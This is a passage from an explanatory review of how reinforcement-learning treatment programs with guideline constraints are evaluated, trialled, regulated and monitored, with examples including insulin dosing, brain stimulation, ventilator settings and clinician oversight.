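In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues suggest asking whether the program had all the variables that influenced doctors' decisions, how many patients the estimate really relies on, and whether the policy would behave as intended in use. For a constrained policy, a report that answers these questions would include:

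- The rules as code, with the guideline edition behind each one, whether it is hard or soft, and what happens when data are missing or no treatment remains.
- Results for the complete system, including any filter, runtime check and fallback.
- Survival and violations as separate figures, with the same survival reward for every policy. Violations need a breakdown by rule and by patient, along with the number of decisions where each rule applied.
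- How often the filter or check changed a recommendation, and how often the system chose each treatment before and after. Gottesman and colleagues found that a program that could only decide on intubation recommended it too often, and that the excess disappeared when it could also choose fluids and vasopressors. Strict rules could likewise push a policy towards whatever they leave available.
- At least two kinds of survival estimate, with uncertainty ranges, the effective sample size and a description of the patients who still count.
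- Simple comparisons: the clinicians, random treatment, no treatment, and the clinicians' most common treatment among those the rules permit. The last of these shows whether the learning adds anything to the rules.
- Repeated training runs. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments.
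- Tests on another hospital and on later years. In the stroke registry, a model trained on patients from before the 2018 guideline update matched only 65% of later treatment decisions.
- The assumptions about confounding, and how strong a hidden factor would have to be to reverse the result.

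## From recommendation to patient: trials, clinicians and regulators

Very few of the treatment programs that researchers have trained on hospital records have ever guided a patient's care. Only three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed included a trial in people, and those on the AI Clinician, VentAI and the guideline-constrained ventilation program of den Hengst and colleagues are not among them. The three trials had 36 patients between them:

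| Treatment | Patients | Compared with | What clinicians did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin for type 2 diabetes (2023) | 16 | no control group | confirmed the doses twice a day | mean blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L within five days |
| Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease (2023) | 4 | constant stimulation | assessed each controller before its use in the clinic | similar symptom control with less energy |
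| Exercises for incontinence after prostate surgery (2026) | 16 | no control group | reviewed uncertain recommendations | median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day over three months |

### The insulin trial

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a program built from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. Its patient model predicts blood sugar at seven points in the day, such as before breakfast and after lunch. Its policy model, trained by interacting with the patient model, chooses insulin doses of 1 to 40 units and plans one day ahead.

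Training minimises the sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{records}} + \varepsilon_1 L_{\text{simulated}} + \varepsilon_2 L_{\text{clinician}}$$

The first term favours recorded doses that led to good blood sugar, and the second does the same for simulated doses. The third penalises any difference between the policy's dose and the clinician's. Wang and colleagues rely on this term to keep doses within a reasonable range. It is a soft constraint based on what clinicians did, not on a written rule. The study uses guideline formulas, such as adding 4 units of long-acting insulin when fasting blood sugar is between 140 and 179 mg/dL, only as a comparison method.

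The reward gives any reading below 70 mg/dL the minimum score of −1, so a reading of 69 scores the same as one of 40, which is an emergency. The patient model's predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L (38 mg/dL) in patients left out of training. In the trial, the target before meals started at 5.6 mmol/L, only 1.7 mmol/L above the threshold for low blood sugar. With errors of that size, a physician's approval was essential.

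The researchers approached the trial in stages. They first compared the program with 15 physicians on the records of 40 past patients. Its doses differed from those of an expert panel by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior ones. They then connected it to the hospital's computer system, and specialists judged its recommendations at the bedside and used those they accepted.

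In the trial, 16 inpatients received doses from the program for up to five days. The physician in charge confirmed the regimen twice daily and could reject it. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Between the first and last 24 hours, mean blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. The share of time below 3.9 mmol/L hardly changed, going from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe low blood sugar.

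These results show that physicians could use the program on a ward for a few days without an obvious problem, but not that it improved care. The patients were in hospital to get their blood sugar under control, with standard meals and frequent measurements. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that clinicians adjusting insulin themselves would lower blood sugar from about 11 mmol/L by 2.5 mmol/L, which is exactly the fall the program achieved. The safety result is also statistically weak, because no severe episodes in 16 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

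### The other two trials

A deep brain stimulator sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain to relieve symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Approved devices used a fixed strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as impaired speech. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to adjust the strength in real time using the brain's electrical signals. They retrained it between monthly clinic visits and used off-policy evaluation to choose which versions to test next. In four patients, the policy controlled symptoms about as well as constant stimulation while using significantly less energy.

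A physician can confirm an insulin dose before a nurse gives it, but can't approve every adjustment of a stimulator that reacts in real time. The stimulator's safety therefore depends on what clinicians check beforehand and on the limits built into the device. The researchers could also gather data in ways that would be unethical in septic shock, such as varying the stimulation strength at random within a set range.

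The incontinence program is the only one of the three described as having an explicit layer for guideline rules. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians can enter contraindications and guideline limits for each patient. The program also sends a recommendation to a clinician when its confidence is low or the patient has complicated illnesses. It usually picks the exercise plan with the highest Q-value, but occasionally tries another within preset safety limits.

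The 16 men leaked less urine after three months, but incontinence after this operation typically lasts 3 to 12 months and then improves. Without a control group, nobody can separate the program's effect from ordinary recovery, so Fan and colleagues present the results as exploratory. The program's reward also scores adherence and engagement instead of continence, so a policy could earn more reward by getting patients to complete exercises that don't help them.

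### A randomised trial of a related program

The closest controlled evidence is a trial by Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, which randomly assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses set by a program called iNCDSS or by senior physicians. One of the three hospitals was also the site of the RL-DITR trial, but iNCDSS comes from separate work by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*. The trial report describes iNCDSS as machine learning and never as reinforcement learning, so the result can't count as evidence for RL-DITR's method.

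Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with the program and 73.6% with the physicians. The researchers had decided in advance to call the program "noninferior" if they could rule out a result more than 6 percentage points worse. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the program met that standard. No patient in either group had severe low blood sugar, but with 75 patients assigned to the program, the true rate could still be up to about 4%.

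The trial provides much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because both groups received the same meals and monitoring. Its results apply to stable patients on specialist wards, since it excluded people with severe kidney disease, severe infections or planned surgery. Dosing rules often matter most for these excluded patients.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials, including this one, found in a search up to July 2026. The trials tested programs ranging from dose calculators to automatic pumps, and one had only six participants. The review found no increase in severe low blood sugar, but most of the trials were small and short, and they were too different to combine into one estimate.

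Insulin is easy to test in a trial because blood sugar responds within hours. A sepsis trial that measures deaths needs far more people. To detect a fall in mortality from 30% to 27% with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,500 patients in each group.

### GLUCOSE: agreement with experts

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes GLUCOSE, a program that recommends hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. Its designers compared it with clinicians using the cases of 20 past patients, without giving any patient the doses it recommended.

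Two endocrinologists, specialists in hormones and diabetes, first wrote down the doses they would have given. In ten patients from the hospital whose data trained the program, GLUCOSE's doses differed from theirs by an average of 0.90 units per hour, and the treating clinicians' doses by 1.97. In ten patients from other hospitals, the figures were 1.90 and 2.24. The endocrinologists had seen the whole record, including how blood sugar responded to each dose, while the treating clinicians had to decide without knowing what came next. GLUCOSE also used only the patient's current state, so its smaller error counts in its favour.

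The designers then asked six other clinicians to choose doses with the full record in front of them. Senior intensive care doctors chose doses slightly closer to the endocrinologists' than GLUCOSE did, and junior doctors and nurse practitioners chose doses slightly further away. None of these differences was statistically significant. Two other senior doctors, who did not know where each set of doses came from, rated GLUCOSE's doses at least as highly as the clinicians' for safety and effectiveness.

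This kind of comparison can reveal doses that experts would consider dangerous. It can't show that patients would do better, because the standard is expert opinion rather than the outcomes of patients who received the dose. With 20 patients, it is also unlikely to include a rare but serious mistake.

Model selection can also inflate the reward estimated from past records. The designers trained 200 models and kept the one with the best estimate on the internal test patients, which favours a model that scored well on them by chance. Its estimated advantage over clinicians was 1.29 points on those patients and 0.39 at other hospitals, whose patients played no part in the choice.

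### VentPilot: an association, not yet a benefit

VentPilot, published in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings and learned from past records and the preferences of intensive care doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on similar methods, summarises the results. The developers built the program with data from 3,002 adults at a Seoul hospital, and tested it on data from 283 adults there and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

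Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. The developers weighted the patients to make the groups more comparable, but nobody had assigned patients to VentPilot's settings. Doctors may simply have agreed with it more often in patients who were easier to treat.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half the patients are stable and average 20 ventilator-free days, and the other half are unstable and average 8. Care matches the program in 70% of stable patients and 30% of unstable ones, and matching has no effect on recovery. Patients with matching care average 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 8 = 16.4 days and the others average 11.6, so the program falsely appears to add 4.8 days. Weighting removes this error only if the records include which patients were stable.

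*Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a 2026 study of herbal prescriptions, also warns that care matching its policy may reflect better-managed patients rather than cause better outcomes. VentPilot's developers likewise call for further clinical evaluation. Their result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, in which patients would be assigned to receive the program's advice by chance and not according to their condition.

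Zhao suggests several steps before a full trial. One is *silent deployment*, in which the program makes recommendations from live hospital data but nobody sees them. This reveals missing measurements, late laboratory results and empty feasible sets without affecting treatment, but not how clinicians will react to the advice. For low-risk decisions, such as when to send an exercise reminder, researchers can use a *micro-randomised trial*, which repeatedly assigns each person an option at random.

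### The clinician as the last safeguard

Most designs for high-risk treatment leave the final decision to a clinician, who can accept, change, delay or ignore the recommendation. Patients then receive the treatments of a joint policy, made up of the program, its rules and the clinician. If q(s) is the probability that the clinician accepts the recommendation in state s, and π_H is what the clinician chooses after rejecting it, the joint policy is

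$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(a\mid s) = q(s)\,\pi(a\mid s) + \big(1-q(s)\big)\,\pi_H(a\mid s)$$

A trial measures the combined performance of the recommendation policy, including any filter or runtime check, and the clinicians who use it. Its result may therefore not carry over to a hospital where clinicians are busier or less experienced. Removing a rule, or changing how the screen presents a dose, can also change the result.

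Two problems weaken this safeguard. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. In *Automation bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled studies of decision support and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Alert fatigue* occurs when people see so many warnings that they stop reading them. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to miss one that matters.

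The insulin trials measured how often physicians accepted advice. Physicians accepted 752 of iNCDSS's 760 recommendations (98.9%). Ying and colleagues see this as a sign of clinical usefulness, and it may be, but a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of whether physicians would catch a dangerous dose. Suppose 2% of recommendations are dangerous and physicians accept 99% of the others. They would accept 97.2% of all recommendations if they caught nine in ten of the dangerous ones, and 99.0% if they caught none. Ten times as many dangerous doses would reach patients in the second case, but the acceptance rate would be only 1.8 percentage points higher.

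Researchers can test this directly by inserting known errors into simulated cases and counting how many clinicians notice. They can also compare rejected recommendations with what an expert panel would have done. Zhao recommends recording how the program presents its advice, how quickly clinicians respond and how they can override it. A response within two seconds, for example, suggests that the clinician did not check the dose.

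If researchers exclude patients whose doctors overrode the program's advice, they are likely to lose the most difficult cases, and the program will look better than it is. Ying and colleagues avoided this by analysing all patients in the groups to which they had been randomly assigned.

### What regulators require

Certification is a separate step from publishing good results. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* describes a program for treating a common stomach infection, and states that nobody should use it to treat new patients yet because it is still under development and uncertified.

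US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about treatment, diagnosis or prevention.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

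The last condition is hard for a learned policy to meet. A filter can display the guideline passage behind a blocked drug, but a Q-value from a neural network gives a doctor little to check. In 2022 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also excluded software for time-critical decisions, where clinicians have no time for independent review. Vasopressor dosing in septic shock would be an example. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This change will seldom help learned policies, which researchers build for decisions with several reasonable options. Software that controls an insulin pump is a device in any case.

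In the European Union, software that informs treatment decisions generally counts as a medical device, and an outside body usually has to assess it before it is sold. The EU's AI Act classifies AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk, so their makers will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The Act specifically requires that the people overseeing a system can stay aware of automation bias.

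In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 for products already covered by EU safety laws. The second group includes medical devices, and therefore most treatment programs. EU medical device law already applies to them, including its requirements for clinical evidence and monitoring after sale.

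### Changing a rule or retraining the policy

A hospital can technically change a threshold in an action filter within minutes, but if the filter is part of an approved device, the change may need a regulator's review. In the United States, the manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Lowering the diabetes program's eGFR threshold for SGLT2 inhibitors from 45 to 20 would change only one number in the code, but it would allow the program to recommend these drugs to patients for whom nobody had tested its recommendations. Retraining can change the recommendation for any patient, even if all the rules stay the same.

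Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers seek advance approval for changes through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the maker described in the original assessment don't require a new assessment.

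A useful plan for a constrained policy could cover new guideline editions. It might let the manufacturer update a threshold after clinicians compare the old and new rules on past patients, provided that undertreatment stays below a stated limit. It would not cover using the program for a new disease.

If clinicians follow 98.9% of a program's recommendations, records from after its release will contain almost no examples of treatments it did not recommend, and the behaviour policy will largely be a copy of the program. Retraining on these records with conservative Q-learning, which favours common treatments, would then reinforce the program's existing recommendations, including its mistakes. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by keeping the older records and marking which decisions followed a recommendation.

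### Monitoring after release

Patients, staff and standards of care change after a program goes into use. Zhao recommends tracking which treatments the program chooses, how patients in each subgroup fare, how often clinicians override it, and whether the quality of the data has changed. A marked shift should lead to a review, a return to the earlier version or a new prospective test.

A program with safety rules needs a more detailed log, because several parts can change a dose before it reaches the patient. For each decision, the log should contain:

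- The measurements the program used, their age, and any that were missing.
- The versions of the policy and the rules.
- The policy's original proposal, the dose after any filter or runtime check, the dose the clinician ordered, and the dose the patient received.
- The rule behind any correction, and the fallback if no treatment was left.
- The clinician's reason for any override.

Comparing the proposed, checked, ordered and received doses helps to locate a fault. If the check often lowers the proposed dose, the policy probably needs retraining. If clinicians keep raising the dose after the check has lowered it, the rule may be wrong or missing an exception. If the ordered dose differs from the dose received, the problem is in delivery.

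Severe harm is too rare to be the only warning sign. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients a month and one in 200 has a severe episode of low blood sugar. If the risk doubles, the hospital will see about two episodes a month instead of one, which could easily be chance. But if each patient receives ten recommendations and the share that clinicians override rises from 10% to 20%, there will be 400 overrides a month instead of 200, and staff would notice within days. They can then look for the cause before the rise in harm is large enough to detect.
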